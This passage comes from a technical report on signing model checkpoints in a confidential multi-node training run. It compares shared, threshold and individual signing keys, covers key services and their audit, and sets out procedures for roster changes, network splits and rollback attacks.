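*QUASI* (Ioffe and Malkhi, 2026) reduces signature size by having each participant sign only a few pieces of the message. It splits a 256-bit hash into 32 pieces and expands these to 96 with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that any two different hashes differ in many places. Each participant signs a small random selection of the 96 pieces. With enough participants, the signed pieces together determine the whole hash. In large groups, each contribution is more than ten times smaller than a full hash-based signature.

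The guarantee is weaker in return. It holds only if the honest participants have already agreed on a single statement and never sign a second one in the same context. A run that crashes and passes step 5,000 again would violate this condition unless the second attempt counts as a new context with new keys. QUASI also relies on contributions from more than two thirds of the group, which means at least 171 of the 256 nodes in the example. A node's contribution doesn't prove that it approved the whole manifest, so a verifier couldn't confirm that two holders of shard 17 signed.

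In Kniep and colleagues' protocol, participants exchange individually signed approvals, without combining them, until each knows that enough of the others agree. This works well inside a group, but to convince an outsider, a participant still has to hand over the full list of approvals.

#### What to use now

For the example run, the simplest solution is to give each node an ML-DSA-65 key in addition to its Ed25519 key and include both public keys in the hash in its report data. The ML-DSA keys add about 500 KB to the roster. The nodes sign ordinary checkpoints with Ed25519 and the final one with both keys. The final list of ML-DSA signatures takes up 847 KB and covers every checkpoint in the run if the manifests form a chain.

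The attestation reports are still vulnerable because the processors sign them with ECDSA, which a quantum computer could also break. A future attacker could forge a report for a key of their own and sign with that key. The operator can guard against this by publishing the hashes of the roster and the final manifest together in a dated public log when the run ends. An attacker who forges a roster decades later could not add its hash to the old log entry.

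## Sharing one signing key among the nodes

If each node has its own key, the verifier has to look up as many as 256 public keys to check a checkpoint. A run could instead have one public key, which the developer publishes at the start. The operator can either give every node a copy of the private key or split the key so that several nodes must cooperate to sign. Companies already offer key copying for confidential VMs. Splitting is an established technique for protecting digital currency, but no published training system appears to sign checkpoints that way.

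### A key service that releases copies

*Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes an open-source framework for running containers inside confidential VMs. Phala, which employs the three, runs a commercial cloud on it, and dstack's project page lists the AI companies OpenRouter and NEAR AI as production users.

dstack can manage keys in two modes, which Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery* compares. In local mode, each VM generates its own keys and never releases them, as the example nodes do. Several VMs cannot share such a key, so Phala recommends the other mode for deployments with multiple nodes. In that mode, a key management service (KMS) runs in its own confidential VM. On Intel hardware, a node gets its key as follows:

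1. The node boots and requests an attestation report from the processor.
2. The node and the service open an encrypted connection, and each checks the other's report.
3. The service confirms that the hardware is genuine and compares the node's measurement with a list of authorised values. It can also look up the measurement on a blockchain.
4. The service derives the key and sends it through the connection.
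5. An agent program in the VM hands the key to the application.

The derivation uses a key derivation function (KDF), which computes any number of separate keys from one secret. In simplified form:

signing key = KDF(root key, application identifier ‖ path)

The service generates the root key once and keeps it. The path is a label the application chooses, such as "checkpoints/v1". According to Phala, the same path always gives the same key within an application, and other applications cannot derive that key. So if 256 nodes run the same application and request the same path, they all receive the same private key.

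#### Which run the key belongs to

zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) explains that the application identifier is by default a hash of the application's configuration file, but stays the same when the developer updates that file. This helps a web application that has to read its old data after an update. It suits a training run poorly, because two runs with the same configuration get the same key, and so does any later version of the code that the service accepts.

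The simplest remedy is for the training image to use the job identifier as the path. The image must accept only one job identifier per boot, as with enrolment.

An operator could also use an update to steal a signing key, and a verifier may not notice. Phala's *Key Management Protocol* describes a similar attack, in which a deployer gets an altered version of a program approved, uses it to copy users' data, and then restores the original. Phala therefore requires every change of authorisation to start on a blockchain, where it leaves a public record. However, the blockchain is optional in dstack's KMS mode, and without it the verifier needs another complete record of the versions the service has approved.

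That record has to continue after the run ends, because the service can derive a shared key again for as long as it has the root key. A program approved a year later could still obtain the key and sign a false, backdated checkpoint. A node key, by contrast, disappears when its VM shuts down.

#### How much one leak matters

A shared key makes signing reliable. If 255 of 256 nodes crash, the last one can still sign, and a replacement node can get the key as soon as it passes attestation. But every node with the key can sign any manifest, and nobody can tell which node made a given signature. A rule that requires two holders per shard therefore can't be enforced, since one node could produce both signatures.

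Suppose each node has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking its key during the run, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy of a shared key leaks is

1 − 0.9999²⁵⁶ ≈ 2.5%.

If each node has its own key and two of a shard's holders must sign, a thief needs two keys from the same shard. There are 64 × 6 = 384 such pairs of nodes, so the chance that a thief gets at least one pair is about 384 × 0.0001², or 1 in 260,000. A flaw in the image that exposes every node's memory would remove this advantage.

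The service is an even better target because its root key gives access to every other key. Phala accepts that the service is therefore a single point of failure, but argues that a program that only manages keys is easier to review thoroughly.

Phala also assumes that attackers will sometimes break into a confidential VM, so the service can change an input to the derivation and withhold the new key from a suspect machine. This protects data that other machines encrypt from then on. It is less useful for signatures, because the suspect machine still has the old key and can backdate what it signs. The verifier would need a dated record of the genuine checkpoints to detect this.

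#### What the audit covered

Two consultants from the security firm zkSecurity examined parts of dstack between 26 May and 13 June 2025. They reported one high-severity problem and seven medium-severity ones. The most serious was that dstack built its firmware in a configuration that trusts the hypervisor, which defeats the purpose of a confidential VM. Phala switched to the configuration intended for an untrusted hypervisor.

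One medium-severity finding was that the service, in the default test setup, returned an application's original keys even after the application's configuration had changed. A malicious host could add a script that runs before the application, receives the keys and sends them out. The script changed the measurement, but the test service never compared the measurement with an approved value. Phala responded by extending the documentation, so safety still depends on the operator setting up a policy.

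Two other findings would matter for a training run. A configuration could name a container image by a changeable label such as "latest", so anyone with access to the image registry could replace the training code without changing the measurement. Phala agreed to require fixed hashes for production use. The library that checks Intel's reports also ignored Intel's lists of revoked certificates, including some revoked because of compromised keys. Phala added the check.

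The consultants did not review the key service, which holds the root key, and recommended a separate audit of it. The project page describes dstack as audited, which is true of the components they examined, but this audit is not evidence that the key service is secure.

#### Phala's signed training manifest

Phala also sells confidential training. According to Phala's *Private Training*, each run produces a signed manifest that ties the code, the datasets, the training settings and a checksum of the model to the registered configuration. This manifest is the closest commercial counterpart to the example's checkpoint manifest, but the only description of it is Phala's own.

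The product page advertises training across several attested nodes, but its single-tenant examples use one to four GPUs, few enough for one server. Most of these examples adapt existing models such as Llama 3.1. The sample manifest has one checksum for the whole model, which is easy to compute when one VM has all the weights. Even with a shared key, the node that signs in the example run would first have to collect signed hashes of 64 shards, just as the coordinator would.

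### Splitting a key into shares

A threshold signature scheme divides a private key among n holders so that any t of them can sign together, while t − 1 cannot. The usual way to divide the key is Adi Shamir's secret sharing, published in 1979. It works because it takes two points to determine a straight line.

The calculation uses whole numbers modulo a prime, which means that only the remainder after division by that prime counts. Modulo 11, for example, 13 becomes 2. To share the secret 7 among three holders so that any two can recover it, a dealer picks a random slope, here 3, and computes points on the line f(x) = 7 + 3x:

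- Holder 1 gets f(1) = 10.
- Holder 2 gets f(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11.
- Holder 3 gets f(3) = 16, which is 5 modulo 11.

The secret is f(0), the point where the line crosses the vertical axis. Holders 1 and 3 can find it by multiplying each share by a weight λ that depends only on the holders' numbers:

λ₁ = 3 / (3 − 1) = 3/2 and λ₃ = 1 / (1 − 3) = −1/2

Dividing by 2 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. The weights are therefore 18 and −6, or 7 and 5 after reduction. The secret is

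7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95 = 8 × 11 + 7,

which is 7 modulo 11.

One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. Holder 1 knows that the secret plus the slope is 10, but for each of the eleven possible secrets, exactly one slope fits. For a larger threshold t, the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial that has t coefficients and therefore takes t points to determine. Real keys use a prime with about 77 digits.

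dstack can protect its root key this way. In the simpler of its two versions, every service node has a full copy, so the key survives as long as one of them does. The other version splits the root key, and an attacker who breaks into fewer than t service nodes learns nothing about it. This does not protect the signing key derived from it, because the service still sends a complete copy to every training node.

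#### Generating a key that nobody has seen

A dealer who creates the polynomial knows the whole key. The dealer can run in an attested VM and erase the key afterwards, but an attacker who breaks into that VM at the right moment gets everything. Distributed key generation removes the dealer:

1. Every node i draws its own random polynomial fᵢ with t coefficients.
2. It sends the value fᵢ(j) privately to each other node j. It also publishes its coefficients, each multiplied by the curve point G, which doesn't reveal them.
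3. Node j checks each value it receives against the published points.
4. Node j adds up the values, including the one from its own polynomial. The sum is its share, wⱼ.

The private key is x = Σ fᵢ(0), a number that no node computes. Any node can compute the public key X = x·G by adding the published points for fᵢ(0).

With 256 nodes, this takes 256 × 255 = 65,280 private messages, each carrying 32 bytes, for a total of about 2 MB. With a threshold of 171, each node also receives about 1.4 MB of published points. A training cluster can easily handle this traffic.

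Coordinating the nodes is harder. They must all agree on whose polynomials count, and the protocol needs a procedure for a node that sends a wrong value or nothing. Each node also needs an attested key so that private messages reach the right machine, which means the run still needs enrolment and a roster. Afterwards, each node should sign the new public key together with the roster's hash, so that a verifier can link the key to the roster.

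### Signing with FROST

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies FROST, the best-documented way to produce Schnorr signatures with a split key. FROST resembles MuSig2, except that the signers hold shares of one key instead of separate keys, and some of them can be absent.

In the first round, each participating node draws two random numbers, rᵢ and uᵢ. It keeps them secret and sends the points Rᵢ = rᵢ·G and Uᵢ = uᵢ·G to the coordinator.

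In the second round, the coordinator sends the manifest's hash m to the chosen nodes along with everyone's points. Each node checks that its own points are on the list and that it is willing to sign this message. It then computes a number bⱼ for every participant by hashing the public key, the message, the list of points and the participant's number. From these it computes

R = Σ (Rⱼ + bⱼ·Uⱼ) and c = H(R ‖ X ‖ m),

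and returns its part of the signature:

sᵢ = rᵢ + bᵢ·uᵢ + c·λᵢ·wᵢ

It then deletes rᵢ and uᵢ. The coordinator adds the parts to get s. Because the weighted shares λᵢ·wᵢ add up to x, s satisfies s·G = R + c·X. This is the ordinary equation for a Schnorr signature, so standard Ed25519 software can check it as it would a signature from a single machine.

The coordinator never learns a secret, and the scheme stays secure even if the coordinator colludes with t − 1 nodes. However, every node chosen for a session has to finish it. If 171 nodes take part and each finishes with probability 0.999, an attempt succeeds about 84% of the time. After a failure, the coordinator has to restart with a different selection of nodes. It can identify a node that sends a wrong value by checking each part separately. Connolly and colleagues point to ROAST, a protocol that runs on top of FROST and ensures that signing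 finishes even if some nodes misbehave.

#### Random numbers that return after a restart

After a session, the coordinator knows everything in the equation for sᵢ except the random numbers rᵢ and uᵢ and the share wᵢ. If the node uses the same rᵢ and uᵢ in three sessions, the coordinator has three equations with three unknowns and can normally solve for the share.

As with MuSig2, the operator can cause this by restarting the node from an old copy of the disk that holds the node's share and prepared random numbers. If the operator also controls the coordinator, two such restarts are enough to give it three answers.

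Zhou and colleagues suggest storing a counter with encrypted data and rejecting any copy whose counter is too low. This requires storing the latest counter value where the operator cannot reset it. It is easier to keep the random numbers only in memory and draw new ones after every restart.

Ordinary Ed25519 avoids bad random numbers by computing the nonce r from the private key and the message. Connolly and colleagues warn that this exposes the key when several parties sign together. Another signer can change its own contribution while the message stays the same, so the honest node would produce a different signature share with the same r.

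### Threshold BLS

BLS signatures avoid the problem because they use no random numbers. Each node sends σᵢ = wᵢ·M, where M is the curve point for the manifest's hash, and the coordinator computes the weighted sum:

Σ λᵢ·σᵢ = (Σ λᵢ·wᵢ)·M = x·M

On a toy curve where arithmetic is modulo 11, holders 1 and 3 from the example above would send 10·M and 5·M. The coordinator would compute 7·(10·M) + 5·(5·M) = 95·M = 7·M, which is the signature for the secret 7.

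Signing takes only one round, and the coordinator can wait for any t valid answers instead of choosing the signers in advance. For a group of 256, this is a major advantage over FROST. The verifier needs software that can compute pairings, but only has to check the result against one public key.

### Does a threshold suit a training run?

Connolly and colleagues recommend that every signer check a message before signing it. In one of their examples, a digital currency, each signer can inspect the whole transaction. A training node, however, can check only one of the 64 entries in a checkpoint's manifest.

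A threshold key that any 171 of the 256 nodes can use therefore has the same gap as a rule that counts 171 signatures, since both can leave 21 shards without a signer. Threshold BLS also hides the gap, because every group of 171 nodes produces an identical signature. With separate keys, even a combined BLS signature comes with a bitmap of the signers, which the verifier can use to check that two holders of every shard signed.

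The coordinator could keep the individual answers σᵢ, which anyone can check against the public points wᵢ·G. Doing so would bring back the list of signatures that the threshold key was supposed to replace. The answers are also weaker evidence than ordinary signatures, because 171 dishonest nodes could pool their shares, recover the polynomial and use it to compute every other node's share, which would let them forge answers from innocent nodes.

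The private key can also be split to match the shards. It is then a sum of 64 parts, x = x₀ + x₁ + … + x₆₃, and the four holders of each shard share one part so that any two can use it. Two holders of shard 17, for example, can produce x₁₇·M, and the coordinator adds up the results for all 64 shards to get x·M. This signature can exist only if two holders of every shard took part, or if someone obtained their shares. Generating the keys takes 12 private messages per group of four, or 768 in total. To prevent rogue-key attacks, each group also has to prove that it knows its part of the key.

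This construction follows from the arithmetic, but nobody appears to have tried it for checkpoints. It enforces the right policy with one short signature, but still hides which two holders signed. It also fixes the policy and the layout when the nodes generate the key, whereas with a list of signatures the verifier can apply a stricter rule later.

### A small signing committee

A better use of threshold signatures is to assign signing to a few machines that can all check the same thing. The example run could have a committee of five small confidential VMs without GPUs, any three of which can sign. This design was also worked out for the example, not taken from a deployed system.

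The training nodes sign the manifest with their own keys as before. Each committee member receives the manifest, the roster and the node signatures, and contributes to the committee's signature only after checking that at least two holders of every shard have signed. All five members can do the full check because it doesn't require access to the shards. Verifying 128 Ed25519 signatures takes about 10 milliseconds.

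Generating a key among five members takes 20 private messages. If each member is available with probability 0.999, independently of the others, fewer than three will be available in only about one in 100 million saves. A replacement member needs a share of the same key, which requires a protocol for moving shares to a new set of machines.

The committee is most useful if different parties run its members. The developer, the cloud provider, the hospital and an auditor could each run one or two, some on Intel and some on AMD processors. No party should control three, so that no single dishonest operator can forge a signature. A flaw in one manufacturer's hardware could still be enough to forge one, because one of the two processor types always runs at least three of the five members. Requiring four signatures instead of three would prevent this if neither type runs more than three members,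 but about once in 100,000 saves, too few members would be available to sign.

An attacker who compromises enough members could still sign a false manifest, so the operator should keep the 128 or more node signatures with each checkpoint. An auditor can then repeat the members' work, while a customer who downloads the model can do a quick check with the committee's public key.

### Threshold signatures that resist quantum computers

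FROST and threshold BLS would both fail against a large quantum computer. Splitting an ML-DSA key is harder because an ML-DSA signer produces candidate signatures and discards those that could reveal something about the key. If several machines share the key, they have to make this check together without exposing the discarded candidates.

Several teams are working on this as part of a public call for threshold schemes that Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, published in January. Teams first present a preview of their scheme and later submit a full package with a specification, code and measurements. By mid-October, NIST had collected 60 previews in three rounds. At least three propose threshold ML-DSA:

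- Quorus uses multi-party computation, in which machines calculate jointly without showing each other their inputs. De Castro (2026), in *Quorus*, describes a modified way of signing whose results still pass the standard ML-DSA check.
- Mithril divides the key into unusually short shares, as the title of its talk in PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026* indicates.
- TALUS joined in the second round.

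The Mithril and TALUS teams reported patents or pending patents that may apply. The previews also include FROST, threshold BLS and TORTL, a proposal for distributed key generation that covers elliptic curves and ML-DSA.

None of these is a NIST standard for threshold signing yet. In January, *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (Brandao, 2026) gave October as the planned date for full submissions. NIST then postponed setting the deadline until after the third round of previews, which ran until 13 October.

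A small committee doesn't need threshold ML-DSA. If it has five members, each can have an ordinary ML-DSA-65 key, and the verifier can require valid signatures from any three. The three signatures take up about 10 KB and show who signed. The developer has to publish five public keys instead of one, but this is a minor inconvenience and lets the committee use a finished standard.

### Choosing a type of key

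Individual keys remain the best default for the example run because the signing policy depends on knowing which nodes signed. A committee is a reasonable addition if customers need a single, easily checked public key. A key service is better suited to encryption, since all nodes may need the same key to read a stored checkpoint after a restart.

The table compares the three types of key for the 256 nodes. The threshold column assumes that any 171 nodes can sign, and the last column assumes that the verifier requires two holders per shard.

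| | Shared key | Threshold key | Individual keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | One compromised node or the key service can forge any checkpoint | A dishonest coordinator can falsify up to 21 shards; stealing the key takes 171 shares | Falsifying a shard takes two of its four holders |
| Availability | Any one node can sign | BLS needs any 171 answers; FROST needs every node chosen for the session | Two holders of every shard must answer |
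| Accountability | Any node could have signed | At least 171 shares were used, but not whose | Every signature identifies a node key |
| Setup | An attested key service and 256 key releases | Enrolment, then 65,280 private messages or a trusted dealer | Enrolment and a signed roster |

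## Nodes that fail, join or leave during the run

When each node has its own key, the roster goes out of date as soon as a machine fails. The replacement generates its own key, and a verifier needs to know when that key was added and who approved it. No published training system appears to sign its membership changes, so the procedure for the example run combines rules from software updates and replicated databases in a new way.

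### How often machines drop out

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, along with 47 planned ones for maintenance and configuration changes. If the failure rate is proportional to the number of GPUs, the example run would have about one unexpected interruption a day.

Newer figures are somewhat better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 figure works out to 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in both cases.

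Some interruptions don't change the roster. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists how the system it describes resolved incidents in two training jobs on 9,600 GPUs. The system removed one or more machines in 143 of 175 incidents in the first job and 80 of 125 in the second. The table scales all four figures to the example's 256 nodes.

| Job | Events counted | Per day in the example | In 50 days |
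|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Unexpected interruptions | 0.97 | 48 |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | All interruptions | 0.59 | 29 |
| ByteDance, three months | Incidents that removed machines | 0.34 | 17 |
| ByteDance, one month | Incidents that removed machines | 0.57 | 28 |

Faulty machines should therefore cause roughly 17 to 28 roster changes in a 50-day run. One change may involve several nodes. When a job hangs and the cause is unclear, ByteDance's system removes a whole group of machines, for example eight, although usually only one or two are faulty.

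ByteDance keeps spare machines ready so that training can resume quickly after a failure. It estimates how many machines might fail together and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases, which is two for a job with 256 machines. The spares install the software and run self-tests in advance. In a confidential run, they could also generate their keys and pass attestation beforehand, so that only the roster has to change when a machine fails.

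### When a node needs a new key

*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) distinguishes failures that let training continue on the same hardware from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. A memory error, for example, may end one process while the GPU remains usable. The paper cites estimates that a restart is enough for 22.7% of failures in ByteDance's largest jobs and 73% in a study with 256 GPUs.

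Restarting a process doesn't restart the VM, so the node key can survive unless the training process itself holds it. A small separate program should hold the key and sign only for the measured training code. Leto similarly uses a separate program to own the memory that holds the model state, and a new training process attaches to that memory after a crash. In tests on A100 GPUs, which have no confidential mode, this made recovery 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best systems that reload checkpoints.

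A VM that restarts needs a new key, even on the same server. Kernel faults and system reboots account for 11.4% of the interruptions in Salpekar and colleagues' data, so the run will need new keys somewhat more often than new machines. *Recipe* (2025), a design for replicated services on confidential hardware, similarly requires a recovering node to pass attestation again and join as a fresh node with a new identifier.

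| Event | Server | Node key | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training process crashes | Same | Same, if a separate program holds it | Same epoch |
| VM restarts | Same | New | New epoch |
| Server breaks | Replaced | New | New epoch |
| Developer changes the training image | Same | New on all nodes | New job |

The event in the last row is common. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts for code or data changes in three months, 17.3% of all incidents on ByteDance's platform. Their system replaces code in place, which took 51 seconds on 256 machines, compared with 545 seconds for a full restart. A confidential run cannot allow in-place replacement, because the nodes' attestation reports would still describe the old code. The new image has a different measurement, so the job that runs it has a different identifier. The new job's description should include the hash of the old job's last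 manifest, so that a verifier can trace the model through both jobs.

Some systems also replace every node when they can't find the cause of a crash, according to *MoFa* (2025), a study of pretraining performance. Replacing every node would destroy all 256 keys at once and leave none of the old nodes to approve the next roster. The operator should restart the processes and keep the VMs running wherever possible.

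### Training while some nodes are missing

Stopping every node after each failure wastes a lot of time at large scale. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job with 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes and needs up to 10 minutes to recover, so only 44% of the time goes into training.

They continue training with the remaining copies of the model while the affected copy recovers. At the start of each step, every copy reports its next step number through a consensus service. The copies with the highest number train as usual. A copy that has fallen behind downloads the current state from them and contributes a gradient of zero, so it receives the same update as the others and can train normally in the next step. This reduced the interruption from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of productive time to 80%.

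PyTorch's torchft library, which is still in development, offers a similar method. A server called the lighthouse determines which copies are healthy and forms them into a quorum, the group that takes part in a step. According to PyTorch's *Coordination (Low Level API)*, the quorum record contains an ID and lists the participants, with the step each has reached and a free-form data field for each.

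In the example run, losing node 17 would interrupt its 64-node copy, while the other three copies continued. This wouldn't yet require a new roster, because the roster lists the nodes that may take part, and the quorum records show which ones did. Every shard would still have three holders, enough for the two-holder signing policy. The manifest should list the copies that contributed since the previous checkpoint, so that a verifier can see when the run was smaller than planned. Each copy could also put the roster's hash in the free data field, so that the others could notice if its roster was outdated.

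### Existing rules for changing a list of keys

The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates, has a good rule for replacing keys. Its numbered root file lists the trusted keys. Version 5, for example, is valid only if it is signed by enough of the keys listed in version 4 and enough of those listed in version 5. The old keys' signatures authorise the change, and the new keys' signatures show that their owners can sign with them. A client that last saw version 2 has to check versions 3, 4 and 5 in order.

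*Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) describes CCF, Microsoft's software for running a shared service on several attested nodes. CCF keeps its node list in the same append-only ledger as the service's data. Each entry holds a node's certificate and its status, such as pending, trusted or retired. The ledger also lists the code versions that a joining node may run. A membership change becomes final only when a majority of the old group and a majority of the new group have stored it.

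When a node leaves CCF, the ledger marks it first as retiring and later as retired, and the node may shut down only after the second mark. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) shows that this delay is necessary because, in simulations, a node sometimes stopped responding before all future leaders had been informed of its retirement, and the network could never make progress again. A training node that leaves for planned maintenance should likewise stay until the new roster takes effect, because the run may need its signature until then.

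The closest deployed model for admitting nodes is Constellation, the confidential version of Kubernetes mentioned earlier. Edgeless Systems' *Microservices* explains how nodes join when the cluster starts or grows. A new node opens an encrypted connection to the join service, which checks the node's certificate and attestation. If both are valid, the node receives a token for joining Kubernetes and a key for its encrypted disk. The documented procedure doesn't include approval by existing members or a job identifier for the new node. A training run could use it to admit machines to the cluster, but would still need a signed roster.

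### The procedure for a roster change

For the example run, these rules lead to the following procedure:

1. The nodes stop training. The coordinator finds the newest manifest that meets the signing policy, and the run will resume from that checkpoint.
2. The enrolment service sends the newcomer a challenge and checks its report, as it did for the original nodes.
3. The service drafts a new roster with the job identifier, the next epoch number, the hash of the old roster, the starting step, the hash of the starting manifest and 256 entries. The remaining nodes keep their keys and attestation reports.
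4. Each remaining node checks that the draft names the last roster it signed and the newest manifest it accepted. It then signs the draft's hash and refuses to sign any other successor to the old roster.
5. The newcomer checks its own entry and the old members' signatures, then signs as well.
6. The new roster takes effect once at least 129 members of the old one have signed. Training resumes once every node on the new roster has signed.

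The last step has two conditions because the new node might crash before signing. The old members can't withdraw their signatures, so the roster for epoch 2 remains valid, but no training takes place under it. The service then drafts a roster for epoch 3 that lists another machine instead.

Two competing drafts could still receive 128 signatures each and block the run permanently. To avoid this, only one service should issue drafts. If it has several replicas, they should use an established consensus protocol to agree on a draft before any node signs.

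#### Replacing node 17

Suppose the run saves a checkpoint every 90 steps, which is every 15 minutes at 10 seconds per step. On the second day, at step 9,040, one of node 17's GPUs has a memory failure. The last signed checkpoint is from step 9,000. A spare server takes over as node 17, and all nodes return to step 9,000, losing about seven minutes of work.

| Field | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|
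| Job identifier | 7c1e…40a9 | 7c1e…40a9 |
| Previous roster's hash | none | b81f…26d0 |
| Starting step | 0 | 9,000 |
| Starting manifest's hash | none | 4ea7…c913 |
| Node 16, public key | 60d2…8f4e | 60d2…8f4e |
| Node 17, public key | 9b04…e17c | 3dc8…72b1 |
| Node 17, challenge | 2f68…b3d5 | d09a…417e |
| Node 17, measurement | e5d2…0f91 | e5d2…0f91 |
| Node 17, one-time token | 51ca…7e06 | a6f3…08dc |
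| Entries | 256 | 256 |
| This roster's hash (stored separately) | b81f…26d0 | 17c5…e9a2 |
| Signatures from the previous roster's members | none | 255 |
| Signatures from this roster's members | 256 | 256 |

Each of the 255 remaining nodes signs once, and that signature covers both of the last two rows. The new Ed25519 signatures take up 16 KB, and the new node adds its own attestation reports. Twenty-eight such changes would add about half a megabyte of signatures. Signing takes far less time than restarting the training software.

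### When the cluster splits in two

Suppose a network fault separates nodes 0 to 127 from nodes 128 to 255. Each half has two complete copies of the model, with two holders of every shard, so both halves could continue training and sign valid checkpoints under the two-holder policy. If each half replaced its missing nodes with 128 new ones, all 256 members of each new roster could sign that roster. The run would then produce two different models with the same job identifier. An operator could cause such a fault deliberately.

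The requirement for 129 old signatures prevents it, because each half has only 128. More generally, two groups of 129 nodes must have at least

129 + 129 − 256 = 2

nodes in common, and a node signs only one successor. If the cluster splits into 150 and 106 nodes, the larger part can continue. After an even split, the run has to wait until the network recovers.

The same danger exists without a roster change if the software can train with missing copies. PyTorch's *Assumptions and Recommendations* warns that two lighthouse servers can form separate quorums, and suggests requiring more than half of the copies. The example's image should therefore require at least three of the four copies to train.

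A threshold of 129 is enough if the nodes follow the rules, but two compromised nodes could sign both successors. With a threshold of q, an attacker needs to compromise at least 2q − 256 nodes to get both successors approved. At a threshold of 192, that is 128 nodes, and the run can still change its roster with 64 nodes missing. Most failures affect far fewer than 64 nodes, so 192 is a better default.

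*IA-CCF* (2021), an extension of CCF for nodes that may send false information, adds a way to assign blame. If an auditor finds two different successors to the same configuration, the nodes that signed both must have broken the rules. An auditor can compare rosters in the same way. *IA-CCF* also limits how many nodes one change may add or remove. For a training run, the job description should also set a minimum size, because successive majorities could otherwise reduce the run from 256 nodes to 129, then 65, then 33.

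### Returning to an old checkpoint

An operator could also restart the run from an old checkpoint several times and keep only the result it prefers. Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues (2017), in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, call this a rollback attack. A confidential program loses the contents of its memory when it restarts, and the host gives it an outdated copy of its stored data. Signatures alone don't prevent this, because the signatures on an old checkpoint are still valid.

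Forbidding every return to an older manifest would be impractical. Wan and colleagues report that engineers sometimes go back a few steps on purpose after changing the code, to check that the new loss curve matches the old one exactly. Returns should therefore be allowed but visible. A new roster that starts from an older manifest should record this and include the hash of the newest manifest. The remaining nodes store the newest manifest, so they can reject a roster that omits its hash.

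Brandenburger and colleagues similarly have the clients of a confidential service keep track of its recent operations, and each client learns when a majority has seen its operation. The usual alternative is a hardware counter that can only increase. Each update may take several milliseconds, which wouldn't matter for a checkpoint every 15 minutes. But the counter is tied to one machine, so a replacement server can't continue it, and a crash between increasing the counter and saving the data looks like an attack.

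A power cut that stops all 256 nodes erases the group's memory and keys. CCF handles a comparable disaster by restarting the service with a new identity, so users know that recent data may be missing. The training run should likewise continue as a new job that references the old job's last roster and manifest. An operator could still hide the most recent checkpoints and blame the power cut. Sending the hash of each manifest to the hospital during the run would let the hospital detect the missing checkpoints.

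### Keys of nodes that have left

Removing a key from the roster doesn't stop it from signing. If the operator removes eight nodes and only one is faulty, the other seven VMs may keep running with working keys. An attacker who controls two departed nodes with the same shard could replace that shard in a manifest. The false manifest would also need signatures for the other shards, but those nodes might sign if the coordinator presented it while they were training. An attacker who collects enough old keys doesn't need help from current nodes. The false checkpoint would carry an old epoch number, and every signing key would have been on that epoch's roster.

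*IA-CCF* recommends that nodes delete their private keys when they leave. A training node should do this as soon as it sees a valid new roster without its key. The operator could keep the roster from reaching the node, so a time limit is also useful. In *Efficient and DoS-resistant Consensus for Permissioned Blockchains* (2018), a node's attested membership ends after 1,000 blocks. A training node could erase its key if it hasn't seen a new manifest for several hours, provided the host can't manipulate the node's clock.

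Neither measure works if someone has already copied the key. Closing each epoch is more reliable. If the manifests form a hash chain and the new roster names the last manifest of the old epoch, the list of genuine checkpoints is fixed from then on. A thief can still sign another manifest for epoch 1, but can't insert it into a chain that the members of epoch 2 have already signed. The last epoch has no successor, so the nodes should sign a closing statement containing the final manifest's hash before they shut down. The final audit can then check the entire chain.

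### What the newcomer loads

A replacement node has to load its shard from storage that the operator controls, so it must check for altered weights. If the whole run has stopped, the new node 17 can simply hash shard 17 while loading it and compare the result with the starting manifest. For a trillion-parameter model, this means hashing 250 GB, which takes 25 seconds at 10 GB per second.

Elastic training makes this harder because a new node may join at a step that has no signed checkpoint. According to PyTorch's *Protocol*, a new node in torchft copies its state from a participant that has taken the most steps. The method assumes all participants at that step have the same state. A compromised node could report a very high step number and then send false weights.

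In the example, node 17 could instead download the shard from node 81 and ask nodes 145 and 209 for their hashes at the same step. It would accept the shard only if at least one of those hashes matched. An attacker would then need to control two holders, as under the signing policy. The nodes should send the data through an encrypted connection between their attested VMs.

The new node also needs its position in the dataset. Salpekar and colleagues save every GPU's position in a shared file at each step so that the run uses each batch exactly once. In a confidential run, an operator who could edit this file could make a node skip or repeat data. The manifest prevents this at checkpoints because it includes these positions. Between checkpoints, the new node should get its position from nodes that are still running.

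### Moving a threshold key to new nodes

If the run uses a threshold key, the replacement node needs a share of it. Resharing provides one without changing the public key or revealing the private key. In the earlier example modulo 11, the secret was 7, holders 1, 2 and 3 had the shares 10, 2 and 5, and any two of them could sign.

Suppose holder 2 fails. Holder 1 draws a new random line that starts at its own share, such as 10 + 2x, and holder 3 does the same with 5 + 4x. They send each member of the new group the value of their line at that member's number. Each member combines the two values with the weights 7 and 5, the same ones that recovered the secret:

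- Holder 1 gets 7 × 12 + 5 × 9 = 129, which is 8 modulo 11.
- The new holder 2 gets 7 × 14 + 5 × 13 = 163, which is 9.
- Holder 3 gets 7 × 16 + 5 × 17 = 197, which is 10.

These shares lie on the line 7 + x, so the secret is still 7. The failed holder's share no longer fits, because the new line has the value 9 at x = 2. But any two old shares still reveal the secret, so the remaining holders must erase their old ones. As in key generation, the holders also publish values for checking the shares.

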